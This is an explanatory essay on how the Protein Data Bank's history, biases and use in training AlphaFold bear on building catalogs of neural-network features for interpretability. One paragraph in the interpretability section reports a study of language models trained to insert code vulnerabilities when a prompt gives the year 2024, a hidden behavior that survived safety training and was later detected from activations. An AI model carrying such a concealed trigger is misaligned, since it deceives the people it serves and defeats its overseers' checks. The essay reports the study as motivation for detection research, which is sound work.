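# From the Protein Data Bank to AlphaFold: what a catalog of protein structures suggests for AI interpretability

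## What are protein structures, and what do they have to do with interpreting AI?

Proteins are large molecules that carry out many of the tasks in living cells, such as speeding up chemical reactions, carrying oxygen and copying DNA. A cell builds each protein as a chain of smaller units. Most chains then fold into a specific three-dimensional shape, and the protein's function depends on that shape. Since 1971, biologists have deposited the shapes they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network that Google's DeepMind laboratory had trained on the archive, predicted newly measured shapes far more accurately than methods based on the physics of folding.

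Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Researchers in some of the field's larger projects have started to catalog a network's internal parts, with a description of each. People can read these catalogs, and engineers can also train a machine on them, as DeepMind did with the PDB, but nobody yet knows which use will matter more.

### A small protein and its shape

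A protein chain is made of small molecules called amino acids, and nearly all organisms use the same twenty kinds. Biochemists give each kind a letter, so a protein's sequence, the order of amino acids along its chain, can be written as a string of letters. One example is protein G, which sits on the surface of streptococcus bacteria and binds antibodies. The part that binds them is a domain, a section of chain that folds on its own, and it is only 56 amino acids long. Position 3 is tyrosine (Y) and position 5 is leucine (L). The bacterium's genome determines the whole order.

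A protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms in space. RCSB PDB's *Hierarchical Structure of Proteins*, a teaching page from the American organization that helps run the archive, describes how this arrangement builds up. Short stretches of the chain coil into alpha helices or extend into beta strands, and hydrogen bonds hold both in place. Strands line up side by side to form sheets. The helices and sheets then pack together into an overall shape, and several folded chains may join into a larger assembly. In the protein G domain, according to *Folding and Stabilization of Native-Sequence-Reversed Proteins*, four strands form a single sheet and one helix packs tightly against it.

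Biologists call the overall arrangement of a protein's backbone its fold, and very different sequences can share one. The protein G domain has the beta-grasp fold, which biologists first recognized in antibody-binding domains like this one and in ubiquitin, a protein that helps regulate how long other proteins last. *A novel superfamily containing the β-grasp fold* lists further examples that bind RNA, carry sulfur or hold clusters of iron and sulfur. As measured structures accumulated, biologists noticed that helices and strands pack together in a limited number of ways, and databases such as CATH and SCOP now sort known structures by how they pack. Some proteins don't fit this classification. RCSB PDB notes that many proteins have "intrinsically disordered" portions, which take no fixed shape or take one only when they bind to a partner.

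Biologists measure protein structures in three main ways. In X-ray crystallography, the source of most entries in the PDB, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and calculate the atoms' positions from the pattern of diffracted spots. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, they place the protein in a strong magnetic field, probe it with radio waves and work out which atomic nuclei lie close together. In cryo-electron microscopy, they image many thousands of copies of the protein frozen in a thin layer of ice, and software combines the views into a three-dimensional map.

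RCSB PDB's *Methods for Determining Structure* notes that experimental data are usually not enough to build an atomic model from scratch, so researchers add what they already know, such as the protein's sequence and the normal lengths of chemical bonds. An entry in the archive is therefore a model supported by experiment, with stronger support for some parts than for others. It can still serve as ground truth, an independently established right answer for checking predictions, because the experiment does not depend on the prediction.

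### Three questions about folding

The phrase "protein folding problem" has referred to several questions. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025) separates them, following distinctions that the biophysicist Ken Dill and his coworkers drew: what shape does a protein have, how does the chain fold into that shape, and why does its sequence produce that shape?

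A protein's shape is a definite set of coordinates. Structure prediction means working out those coordinates from the protein's sequence alone. For the protein G domain, a correct prediction puts four strands and a helix in the right places, and anyone with the measured structure can check the prediction against it.

A protein chain reaches its structure through a physical process called folding. Cyrus Levinthal showed why this process is puzzling. A chain of 100 amino acids has at least 3²⁰⁰ possible conformations, or more than 10⁹⁵. Trying one every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds would take about 10⁸⁰ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Yet *Electronic polarization stabilizes tertiary structure prediction of HP-36* reports that the villin headpiece, a 36-amino-acid fragment that is one of the smallest proteins able to fold unaided, folds in 10 to 100 microseconds. The chain therefore cannot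 be trying every conformation, and a theory of folding has to describe the routes it takes. In protein G, six amino acids that mostly avoid water appear to form a nucleus around which the rest of the domain settles.

The shape a protein sequence folds into depends on the balance of forces between its atoms. Proteins with similar sequences usually have similar folds, a pattern that *Fold-switching proteins* traces through decades of data, but protein engineers have built exceptions. Two designed proteins, GA98 and GB98, differ only at position 45. With tyrosine there, the chain takes protein G's fold of four strands and a helix, but with leucine, as *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* describes, it becomes a bundle of three helices. The function also changes, and *Amino-Acid Characteristics in Protein Native State Structures*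 notes that the first shape binds antibodies and the second binds serum albumin, a common blood protein. Both versions are barely stable and unfold at around 36 °C, so engineers had made a pair in which a small change could switch the fold, and few natural proteins are like this. Still, a full account of how sequence determines shape would have to explain why this one amino acid changes the fold.

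Correctly predicting a protein's shape doesn't necessarily explain how the chain folds or show whether it will fold. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) compares structure prediction from the PDB to skipping to a film's last scene, where the viewer learns how it ends but not why. The patterns in the PDB come from proteins that have already folded, so a program can use them without representing the folding process. Balasco and colleagues tested AlphaFold on versions of the protein G domain that combined up to eight mutations, each of which experiments had shown to be severely destabilizing. AlphaFold still predicted the normal shape. This was one type of test on one protein, but it shows how a program can predict the shape a chain would have if it folded without reliably indicating whether it would fold.

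Much of the disagreement over whether AlphaFold "solved" protein folding comes from people answering different questions. John Moult, who co-founded the field's blind prediction contest, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, and Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), points out that the phrase applies to a specific benchmark. Chen and colleagues reserve "solved" for accurate predictions from first principles of physics and chemistry, so their position and Moult's can both be right.

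### What researchers look for inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. A neuron is one unit in a layer, with one activation for each piece of input it processes. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training sets the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. It uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

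Testing a model's behavior does not close that gap, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 in prompts would have found nothing wrong. In later work, a simple classifier using the models' activations detected the trigger almost perfectly. Results like this are why researchers hope interpretability will help detect deception, locate dangerous capabilities and control models more reliably. Scientific curiosity is also a motive. But according to Barez and colleagues, the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

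Neurons look like the natural parts to study, but many of them don't fit a short label. A researcher could label a neuron "blue" if its activation were high whenever the word "blue" appeared and near zero otherwise, and if raising its activation pushed the model's output toward blue things. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity.

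Interpretability researchers have therefore turned to features. The activations at one point in a network form a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept, and the further the arrow extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use many more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions would then be nearly, but not all exactly, at right angles to one another, and each neuron would take part in many features, which would explain polysemantic neurons.

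To find features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its first half, the encoder E, converts a list of activations h into a longer list z, often several times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half, the decoder D, rebuilds the original activations by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero entry. In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small on average over a large body of text:

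‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h).

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which penalizes using many directions at once. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two. After training, the decoder's directions form a dictionary of unlabeled candidate features. A person, or more often another language model, then labels each feature by describing what the passages on which it is most active have in common.

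Researchers have not settled how far to trust the result. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, that neurons can become polysemantic even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that SAEs can find interpretable directions whether or not the hypothesis is true. Features may duplicate one another. A specific feature may also "absorb" a general one, so that the general one is inactive in cases where it should be active. Some extracted features may have no causal effect on what the model does. Biologists can check a doubtful position in a protein structure against the diffraction data, but AI researchers have no equally settled way to check a feature's label.

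### What a catalog is for

An interpretability catalog is a systematic collection of a network's neurons, features or circuits (groups of connected parts that together produce some behavior), with a description of what each one does. Building a catalog takes a lot of computing and labor, and it could have two quite different benefits.

One way to learn from a catalog is for people to study the entries, notice a regularity and explain it. Chen and colleagues give the classic example. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler found three laws in the records, and Isaac Newton explained the laws with a theory of gravitation. Interpretability researchers also mostly want people to understand what they find. Some want a complete causal account of how a model computes, while others would settle for enough insight to monitor a model or steer it away from particular behavior.

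The catalog's other use is as training data for a program that can then handle cases the catalog does not contain. People don't have to read most of the entries or understand how the program uses them. For proteins, such a program takes a sequence and predicts a structure. The counterpart for neural networks would be a trained interpreter, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations or to predict its behavior from them. A trained interpreter might be accurate and still not give people an explanation, much as a correct protein structure does not show how the chain folded.

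Was the PDB more useful for teaching people or as a training set, and which use is more likely for catalogs of neural networks? The answer affects how to design a catalog. Human readers need descriptions they can understand, and they may learn a great deal from a few well-chosen entries. A training set needs many examples in a uniform format, with answers reliable enough to learn from.

How complete the catalog has to be also matters. A catalog can be exhaustive, containing every item of its kind, or representative, containing enough variety that the missing items resemble those it has. By number of proteins, the PDB is far from exhaustive. Bibel's *A Guide to PDB Structures and the RCSB PDB* reports over 230,000 experimentally determined structures in May 2025, while the AlphaFold database has predictions for roughly 200 million known proteins, nearly a thousand times as many.

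The gap could be much smaller if we count folds. Chen and colleagues argue that only a limited number of backbone arrangements are physically possible for a single domain. Their example is lysozyme from hen's eggs, a protein of 129 amino acids with about ten segments, each either a helix or a strand. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The loops between segments multiply this number, but most loops are short and leave the chain little freedom, and the overall limit they cite is about 10,000 arrangements. This estimate covers only the backbones of compact, folded domains, not the ways domains combine or the shapes of disordered proteins.

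It is harder to say what "every item" would mean for a neural network. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, but features are harder to count. The researcher chooses the size of the SAE's dictionary before training, and the superposition hypothesis sets only a lower limit on how many features there are. If features came in a modest number of recurring kinds, as protein domains seem to, a sample of them might be enough to train a good interpreter. Otherwise, the interpreter could get the features left out of the catalog wrong.

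## How was the Protein Data Bank built?

Crystallographers started the PDB to make it easier to share structures. Before then, a laboratory that wanted the coordinates of another group's protein had to ask for a box of punched cards, with one atom on each card. Myoglobin, a small protein that stores oxygen in muscle, took more than 1,000 cards, according to *The Protein Data Bank*, a history by one of the crystallographers who first proposed an archive. At a symposium in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1971, the chemist Walter Hamilton offered to house a shared collection at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He agreed to run it jointly with Olga Kennard, who headed a data center for crystal structures in Cambridge, England, and the archive opened that October. The National Science Foundation, which has funded the archive since 1975, puts the first inventory at seven structures in its overview,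 *Protein Data Bank*.

### From voluntary to compulsory deposits

In its first decade, the archive depended on voluntary contributions. Few groups determined protein structures, and the archive's supporters wrote to or telephoned researchers who had published new papers to ask for the coordinates of their structures. By the end of 1979, the archive held 53 entries, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*.

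Structures became easier to determine in the 1980s. Biologists could clone a gene into bacteria and produce large amounts of its protein. Particle accelerators called synchrotrons supplied much more intense X-rays, and computer graphics replaced the wire models researchers had built by hand. Journals printed more and more pictures of proteins, but authors did not have to release the coordinates behind them.

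Some researchers feared that this data would disappear. *Anticipating innovations in structural biology* (Berman, Lawson and colleagues, 2018) describes how they campaigned to change the rules. From about 1982, committees worked out what authors should deposit. Fred Richards of Yale University organized a petition, which many leading structural biologists signed. After long arguments over timing, the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989. Authors were to deposit coordinates when they published and release them within a year. They had up to four years to release the underlying X-ray measurements.

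Funders and journals enforced the guidelines. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health, required its grantees to deposit their structures, and nearly all journals eventually made deposition a condition of publication. The archive released 74 structures in 1989 and 1,289 in 1994. Better methods account for some of that increase, but the rules let the archive grow as fast as the field.

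Brookhaven ran the PDB until 1998, when an American consortium, the Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics (RCSB), took over. In 2003, the RCSB joined with centers in Britain and Japan to form the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB). The partners agreed to maintain one archive under one set of rules. At first, they processed entries with two different software systems and had to exchange files regularly to check that the results matched. They introduced a common system in 2014. They also revised older entries, standardizing the names of atoms and correcting molecules that depositors had described inconsistently.

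The archive had 61,812 entries in 2009 and passed 200,000 in 2023. wwPDB (2026) announced 250,441 entries in March 2026, and PDBj (2026), the Japanese partner, listed 253,091 on May 6. Researchers submitted about 21,000 new structures in 2025, a record. The partners expect to run out of four-character entry identifiers by 2028 and have designed longer ones.

### What an entry contains

The main part of an entry is a table of atoms. In an entry for the protein G domain, for example, one row would identify the central carbon atom of the tyrosine at position 3 and give its x, y and z coordinates in ångströms. An ångström (Å) is one ten-billionth of a meter, and two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart. Another column indicates how much the atom's position appears to vary. The entry also lists the protein's sequence, any small molecules bound to it and details of the experiment.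 A typical entry has about 400 distinct items of data, according to *The Protein Data Bank*.

Depositors must now submit their measurements too. This became compulsory for X-ray structures in 2008, and the partners later made similar rules for NMR and cryo-electron microscopy. For an X-ray structure, the measurements are called structure factors, and they record the strength of each diffracted spot. Other researchers can use them to test how well the atomic model fits the experiment. A common measure of the misfit is

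R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|,

where |F_obs| is the amplitude derived from a measured spot and |F_calc| is the amplitude calculated from the model. The sums run over all the spots, and a lower R means a better fit. Crystallographers adjust the model to reduce R, so a low value could partly reflect overfitting. They therefore leave a small share of the spots out of the adjustment and calculate the same ratio for those spots alone. Machine-learning engineers hold back test data for the same reason.

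An entry also states its resolution, which measures the finest detail the data can show, so smaller numbers are better. At about 1 Å, individual atoms are distinct. At about 3 Å, researchers can usually trace the chain and place its larger side groups, but they rely more on known chemistry for the exact positions.

The wwPDB partners issue a validation report for every new structure. Their software checks for unlikely bond lengths and angles, atoms that are too close together, and places where the model fits the measurements poorly. It also ranks the structure against others in the archive. The partners update these rankings as the archive grows. PDBj's *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB and EMDB Entries* (2026) announced new percentiles based on the archive at the end of 2025. Much of this system dates from 2008, when critics alleged that twelve published structures rested on fabricated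 data. The partners set up a group of experts to recommend better checks, and the ones the group tested could pick out the suspect structures.

The file format has also changed. The 1976 format copied the 80 columns of a punched card. People could read it easily, but it limited the number of atoms in a file and left some relationships between items implicit. Its replacement, mmCIF, has a dictionary of more than 3,000 definitions that software can read, and it states explicitly how the items relate. Its designers released it in 1996, but structural biologists were slow to adopt it until larger structures made the old limits a serious problem.

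Researchers built the Protein Data Bank to preserve their results, check one another's work and reuse old structures, not to train neural networks. Crystallographers in particular needed accurate coordinates, because they can use a known structure as a starting point for solving a related one. They now solve more than 90% of new X-ray structures this way, starting from either a measured or a predicted structure.

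Because of these uses, the entries already had most of the properties required of training labels, the right answers that a program learns to reproduce. Each protein entry pairs a sequence with its coordinates. Names and units are consistent, so software can read the whole archive without a person interpreting each file. Engineers can use resolution and validation scores to exclude weak entries. When an experiment fails to locate part of a chain, depositors usually leave those atoms out, so a training program can skip them instead of learning from a guess.

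Release dates are useful too, because engineers can train a program on structures released before a certain day and test it on later ones. The wwPDB partners have saved a copy of the archive every year since 2005, so other researchers can reconstruct what was available at the time.

### An uneven sample

The PDB records the proteins that laboratories chose to study and managed to solve. Many of its entries are near-duplicates. An analysis published in 1992, when the archive had fewer than 1,000 entries, found that its sequences were about sevenfold redundant. Some of this repetition was deliberate. Berman and colleagues count 566 structures of variants of one enzyme, the lysozyme of the T4 virus. Researchers made these variants to study how mutations affect folding and activity. Berman and colleagues also count more than 250 structures of an HIV enzyme bound to different small molecules.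 Such series can reveal a lot about mutations or drugs, but the fold is much the same each time.

Medicine has also shaped the collection. The archive has more than 4,600 structures of proteins from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. These make up roughly 2% of the archive, though the virus has only about thirty proteins. A study of 171 drugs approved in the United States between 2010 and 2018 found that, for about a fifth of them, the archive had more than 100 structures of the drug's target. By contrast, the archive covers only about 4% of the proteins of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that biologists study intensively.

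Experimental methods add a further bias. RCSB PDB (2026) lists 251,806 entries on April 1, 2026, and 203,089 of them (81%) came from X-ray crystallography. This method needs crystals, but proteins in cell membranes are often hard to produce and crystallize, and flexible proteins may not form regular crystals at all. This bias is weakening. Cryo-electron microscopy, which needs no crystals, accounted for 45.3% of the structures deposited in 2025, compared with 53.1% for X-ray crystallography.

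### The attempt to cover every protein family

By the late 1990s, biologists were sequencing genes much faster than they could determine structures. In 2000, NIGMS launched the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), which came closer than any other American project to cataloging protein structures exhaustively. Its planners intended to sort known sequences into families, determine the structures of only representative members, and use homology modeling for the rest. In homology modeling, a program builds a model of one protein by adapting the known structure of a relative. The planners favored targets whose sequences were less than about 30% identical to that of any protein with a known structure.

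In *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*, John Norvell, who directed the program, described a plan to spend $600 million over ten years. The first phase cost $270 million by his account and produced 1,200 structures. Much of the money went into automation. The program's centers used robots to purify and crystallize proteins and to mount crystals in X-ray beams, and wrote software to speed up the analysis. Science (2008) reported that one center was completing about 180 structures a year. Its head, Andrzej Joachimiak, had once spent more than two years with six colleagues on one large protein. By the end of the program, the centers had contributed nearly 7,000 structures.

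The centers also found many more unfamiliar proteins than other laboratories did. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, which outside scientists wrote in 2007, used a count that gives less weight to proteins whose sequences are at least 25% identical to others with known structures. By that measure, 71% of the protein chains from the PSI were novel, compared with 16% of those from outside its four largest centers. But a protein with a novel sequence doesn't necessarily have a new fold. According to *The Protein Data Bank*, only about 10% of the structures added to the archive since 2000 had new folds, regardless of who determined them.

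Even the PSI could not sample proteins evenly. Its tracking database listed more than 330,000 targets, and only about 2% of them led to a structure. Some targets may have dropped out for reasons other than failure, but the assessment panel noted that the automated process favored proteins that were easy to produce, purify and crystallize.

### Was it worth the money?

Petsko (2007), a structural biologist at Brandeis University, made the harshest case against the PSI in *An idea whose time has gone*. He asked, "Do we really need a catalog of structures?" He thought each new structure had been valuable when biologists knew almost none, but added little once the archive held tens of thousands. Homology models were often inaccurate when the two proteins' sequences were less than about 50% identical. A measured structure could also mislead. When chemists were developing the leukemia drug Gleevec,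 the only available structure of its target showed an open form of the protein, but the drug binds to the closed form. Petsko estimated that the PSI's annual budget could pay for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants for studying proteins to answer specific questions. *An idea whose time has come* (2007), by members of similar European projects, defended the PSI's approach.

The assessment panel praised the PSI's technology but rejected its central goal. Biologists had recently sorted about 10 million protein sequences into 300,000 clusters. By the panel's rough estimate, about 10,000 of these had a known structure, and the PSI had supplied 15% of those, or about 0.5% of all the clusters. New sequencing kept adding more clusters. The panel also objected that biologists could learn little from most of the structures about what the proteins did. It concluded that the large centers were "not cost-effective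 in terms of benefit to biomedical research."

Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied in a preface to the panel's report. He accepted that the number of families was growing, but said that most new families had only a few known members and that most new sequences belonged to families biologists already knew. A program that concentrated on the large families could therefore provide a starting model for many proteins, even if it never reached most of the families. Berg also said that experiments had assigned a function to about 35% of the PSI's structures, and computational analysis had assigned one to another 45%.

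Other defenders told *Science* that the cost of a structure had fallen from about $250,000 in 2000 to $66,000 in 2008, and that the PSI was contributing about 40% of the archive's novel structures. By one estimate, those structures let researchers build more than 40,000 homology models that would otherwise have been impossible. The $66,000 figure was the cost once production was established, and the average over the whole program was much higher. The panel's budget figures imply spending of roughly $580 million by the end of the 2007 fiscal year, or more than $200,000 for each of the 2,700 structures completed by then, although the money also paid for new methods that other laboratories adopted.

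The critics and defenders mostly argued about biological function and homology models. The panel did consider whether a more varied archive would improve prediction methods, and it found no compelling evidence that more novel structures would have a decisive effect on homology modeling. John Moult, who ran the field's blind prediction contest, CASP, told *Science* that the added structures were already making a "very significant contribution" to better models. CASP has taken place every two years since 1994 and uses structures that laboratories have not yet published. The PSI supplied most of its test structures in this period, so it also helped the field measure its progress. David Baker, who designs new proteins, said his group searched the entire archive for shapes it could adapt, a benefit he doubted the PSI's planners had anticipated.

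AlphaFold 2's success in 2020 suggests the panel was too pessimistic about prediction, but it doesn't show that the PSI was worth its cost. The program's structures make up less than 3% of today's archive, though they account for a larger share of its variety. To judge their value for AlphaFold, researchers would need to know how much worse it would have performed without them.

NIGMS changed the PSI in 2010 to focus on proteins that biologists considered important. In September 2013, NIGMS announced it would wind the program down. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* reported that an advisory council had judged the program successful but thought it had run its course. NIGMS was also under pressure from budget cuts and wanted to put more money into research that scientists proposed themselves. The PSI ended in 2015. It had received about $70 million a year, which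 would come to roughly $1 billion over fifteen years.

### The cost of replacing the archive

Repeating the experiments behind the whole PDB would cost far more. One estimate put the replacement cost at about $21 billion in 2023, when the archive had 214,070 structures. That estimate assumes an average of roughly $100,000 per structure, close to the assessment panel's figure for the PSI. The total would be about $14 billion at the $66,000 that the PSI's defenders claimed in 2008, and more than $50 billion at their figure for 2000.

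Running the archive costs far less than determining the structures in it. In 2023, RCSB PDB budgeted about $7.5 million in federal grants to process new entries, preserve the collection and distribute it. Processing a new structure cost about $420. Laboratories had already paid for the experiments, mostly with grants for research on particular proteins, so the archive's funders never had to justify spending $21 billion on a catalog. Someone rebuilding the collection only as a training set could probably spend less, since they might not need so many structures of the same protein, such as the 566 versions of one lysozyme.

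## How well could physics predict protein structures?

If physical forces make a protein chain fold into one shape, a program with an accurate description of those forces could in principle calculate the shape from the sequence, without an archive of known structures. Biophysicists pursued this approach for about fifty years before AlphaFold 2. They learned a lot about why proteins fold, but their programs rarely produced an accurate structure for an unfamiliar protein.

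### Why the sequence should be enough

The classic evidence comes from ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids that cuts RNA. Four disulfide bonds, each linking two sulfur-containing amino acids, hold its chain in place. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health broke these bonds and unfolded the chain in a strong solution of urea. The eight freed amino acids could pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways. Under the right conditions, the chain refolded and formed the one natural set of pairs.

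A variation on this experiment was even more convincing. In his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles That Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1972) described how his group let the disulfide bonds re-form while the chain was still in urea. This produced a mixture of wrong pairings with about 1% of the enzyme's normal activity. When the group removed the urea and added a little of a chemical that lets the bonds swap partners, the mixture gradually turned back into normal ribonuclease, with no other protein to guide it.

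Anfinsen explained these results with what he called the thermodynamic hypothesis. In its normal surroundings, a protein takes the structure that gives the whole system, including the water around it, the lowest Gibbs free energy:

G = H − TS.

H is the enthalpy, which falls when atoms form favorable contacts. S is the entropy, which rises with the number of ways the chain and the water can arrange themselves, and T is the temperature. On this view, structure prediction is an optimization problem. A program needs a formula for the free energy of each possible shape and a way to find the lowest value.

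The rule has exceptions. Cells make insulin by folding a longer chain and then cutting out a segment. When Anfinsen's group exposed finished insulin to an enzyme that reshuffles disulfide bonds, the insulin lost its natural pairings. The remaining sequence was no longer enough to restore them.

### How a chain could find its shape

Levinthal's objection to a random search also holds for a much simpler chain. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) considered a chain of 100 links, each with only three possible states. Trying all 3¹⁰⁰ combinations at 10¹³ per second would take roughly 10²⁷ years.

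In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) concluded that nearby amino acids quickly form stable local arrangements, which then guide the rest of the chain. He also doubted that the final structure had to have the lowest free energy, since it might only be stable enough to survive in a cell. If he was right, a program could find the lowest-energy shape and still predict the wrong structure. His evidence included a bacterial enzyme that re-formed fastest at 37 °C but, once formed, withstood 90 °C. Some mutant versions re-formed only at lower temperatures but were just as stable afterwards. However, the slow step was the joining of two chains, so the experiment was weaker evidence about how a single chain folds.

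Zwanzig and colleagues showed that a small bias would make the search fast. In their model, each link is either correct or in one of ν incorrect states, and being incorrect costs an energy U. Links change independently of one another. The average time until all N links are correct is approximately

τ ≈ (1 + K)ᴺ / (N k₀), where K = ν e^(−U/kT).

Here k₀ is the rate at which a correct link becomes incorrect, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. With two incorrect states per link and no energy penalty, K is 2, so the numerator is the 3¹⁰⁰ of a random search. If the penalty is 2kT, K drops to about 0.27 and the numerator to about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Zwanzig and colleagues assumed that incorrect links become correct at a rate of 10⁹ per second, so k₀ is about 2.7 × 10⁸ per second and τ is about one second. The model omits most of what happens in a real protein, but it shows that a chain doesn't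 need a detailed route to avoid Levinthal's problem.

Dill and Chan (1997) developed this idea in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, describing folding as movement across a landscape. Each point on the landscape is one shape of the chain, and its height is the free energy of that shape, leaving out the chain's entropy. If folding were a random search, the landscape would be flat with a single hole. Dill and Chan argued that it is more like a funnel. As the chain forms favorable contacts, it moves downhill and has fewer shapes left to explore. Different molecules start from different places and take different routes to the same low point. A protein can therefore reach its lowest free energy quickly.

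Real landscapes also have bumps and side valleys where a chain can get stuck. According to *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations*, evolution has favored proteins whose landscapes are relatively smooth and whose folded shapes are clearly more stable than the alternatives. This helps explain why natural proteins fold reliably. But to predict a protein's structure, a program still has to find the bottom of that protein's funnel.

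### Simulating every atom

Molecular dynamics is the most literal way to do this. It relies on a force field, a formula for the potential energy of a collection of atoms. A typical force field has the form

E = Σ k_b(b − b₀)² + Σ k_θ(θ − θ₀)² + Σ k_φ[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ {4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶] + C q₁q₂/r}.

The first two sums treat bond lengths b and bond angles θ as springs, and the third gives the energy of twisting the chain by an angle φ. The last sum covers pairs of atoms not bonded to each other. Two such atoms repel strongly when very close and attract weakly when slightly farther apart. Their electric charges, q₁ and q₂, add an attraction or repulsion that depends on the distance r between the atoms. The remaining symbols are constants, which chemists set using experiments and quantum-mechanical calculations.

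To simulate folding, a researcher places an unfolded chain in a box of simulated water and gives the atoms random velocities that match the chosen temperature. The program calculates the force on each atom from the slope of E and uses Newton's second law to find its acceleration. It then calculates where the atoms will be about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) later and repeats the process from those positions. A simulated millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. If the force field is accurate and the simulation runs long enough, a stable protein should eventually spend most of its time near its natural structure.

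D. E. Shaw Research, a laboratory in New York, built a supercomputer called Anton specifically for these calculations. Anton ran them at least ten times as fast as conventional computers, according to *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, a 2018 review. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used Anton to simulate 12 proteins of between 10 and 80 amino acids with a single force field. Eleven folded into structures that matched experiment. The twelfth was unstable in the simulation, so the researchers replaced it with a protein of the same overall shape, which did fold. They observed more than 400 folding or unfolding events in about 8 milliseconds of simulated time.

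They measured accuracy by root-mean-square deviation (RMSD):

RMSD = √(Σ dᵢ² / n),

where dᵢ is the distance between the simulated and measured positions of amino acid i after a program has laid one structure over the other, and n is the number of amino acids. For 8 of the 12 proteins, the most representative folded structure was within 2 Å of the experimental one. The three largest errors were all in bundles of three helices, which may point to a small flaw in the force field. Some of the difference might also be real, since the simulations ran at higher temperatures than the experiments.

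The simulations also showed how the chains folded. One of the 12 proteins, a redesigned version of the protein G domain, folded by two routes that differed in which pair of neighboring strands formed first. Earlier experiments had found that natural protein G forms one pair first, and a different redesigned version forms the other pair first. The simulated protein's sequence was intermediate between those two. Most of the other proteins followed one main route.

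### Why simulation did not scale

The Anton proteins were unusually easy to simulate. In *The protein folding 'speed limit'*, Kubelka, Hofrichter and Eaton (2004) estimated that a chain of N amino acids needs at least about N/100 microseconds to fold, and recommended simulating proteins close to this limit. Nine of the 12 Anton proteins represented folds from their review. Karplus (1997) put more typical folding times at milliseconds to seconds. One second is 125 times the total time simulated in the 2011 study. Larger proteins also have more atoms and need more water around them, so each simulation step takes more computation.

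A faster computer would not have fixed errors in the force field. A folded protein is often only slightly more stable than the unfolded chain, because the large energies that favor and oppose folding nearly cancel. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* warns that even minor errors could therefore give some other shape the lowest free energy, in which case a longer simulation would more reliably reach the wrong answer. The 2011 results were encouraging on this point, but they came from small proteins whose structures, or those of close relatives, the researchers already knew.

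### Borrowing from the archive

Long before AlphaFold, the most successful prediction programs reused structures from the PDB instead of simulating the folding process.

The simplest method was template-based modeling, which includes the homology modeling that the Protein Structure Initiative relied on. A program searches the archive for a protein with a similar sequence, lines up the two sequences, copies the backbone wherever they match, and then builds the missing loops and side groups. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), by the structure-prediction researcher couteiral, gives 25–30% identical amino acids as a rough minimum and describes the method as closer to copying than to prediction. Heinzinger and Rost write in *Artificial Intelligence Learns Protein Prediction* that such methods largely dominated CASP for years. Improving on the copy was difficult, and in the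 early contests many attempts to adjust the best template made it worse.

Rosetta, which David Baker's group developed at the University of Washington, was one of the leading programs for proteins that had no usable template. It looks for a low-energy structure, in keeping with Anfinsen's hypothesis, but builds that structure from pieces of known ones. It divides the target sequence into overlapping windows of three or nine amino acids. For each window, it searches the PDB for short stretches of chain with similar sequences and lists the shapes they take.

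The program then starts with an extended chain, picks a window at random and bends it into one of the listed shapes. It keeps the change if the overall score E goes down. If E goes up by ΔE, it keeps the change with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is an adjustable setting that plays the role of temperature. Accepting some bad moves lets the chain escape poor arrangements. After many thousands of moves, the program saves the result and starts again. Researchers generate thousands of candidates this way, refine the promising ones with a more detailed score and choose among them.

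Rosetta's score also draws on the archive. Some of its terms are statistical potentials, which convert the frequency of an arrangement in known structures into something like an energy. For two amino acids at a distance d, the usual formula is

E(d) = −kT ln[P_observed(d) / P_expected(d)].

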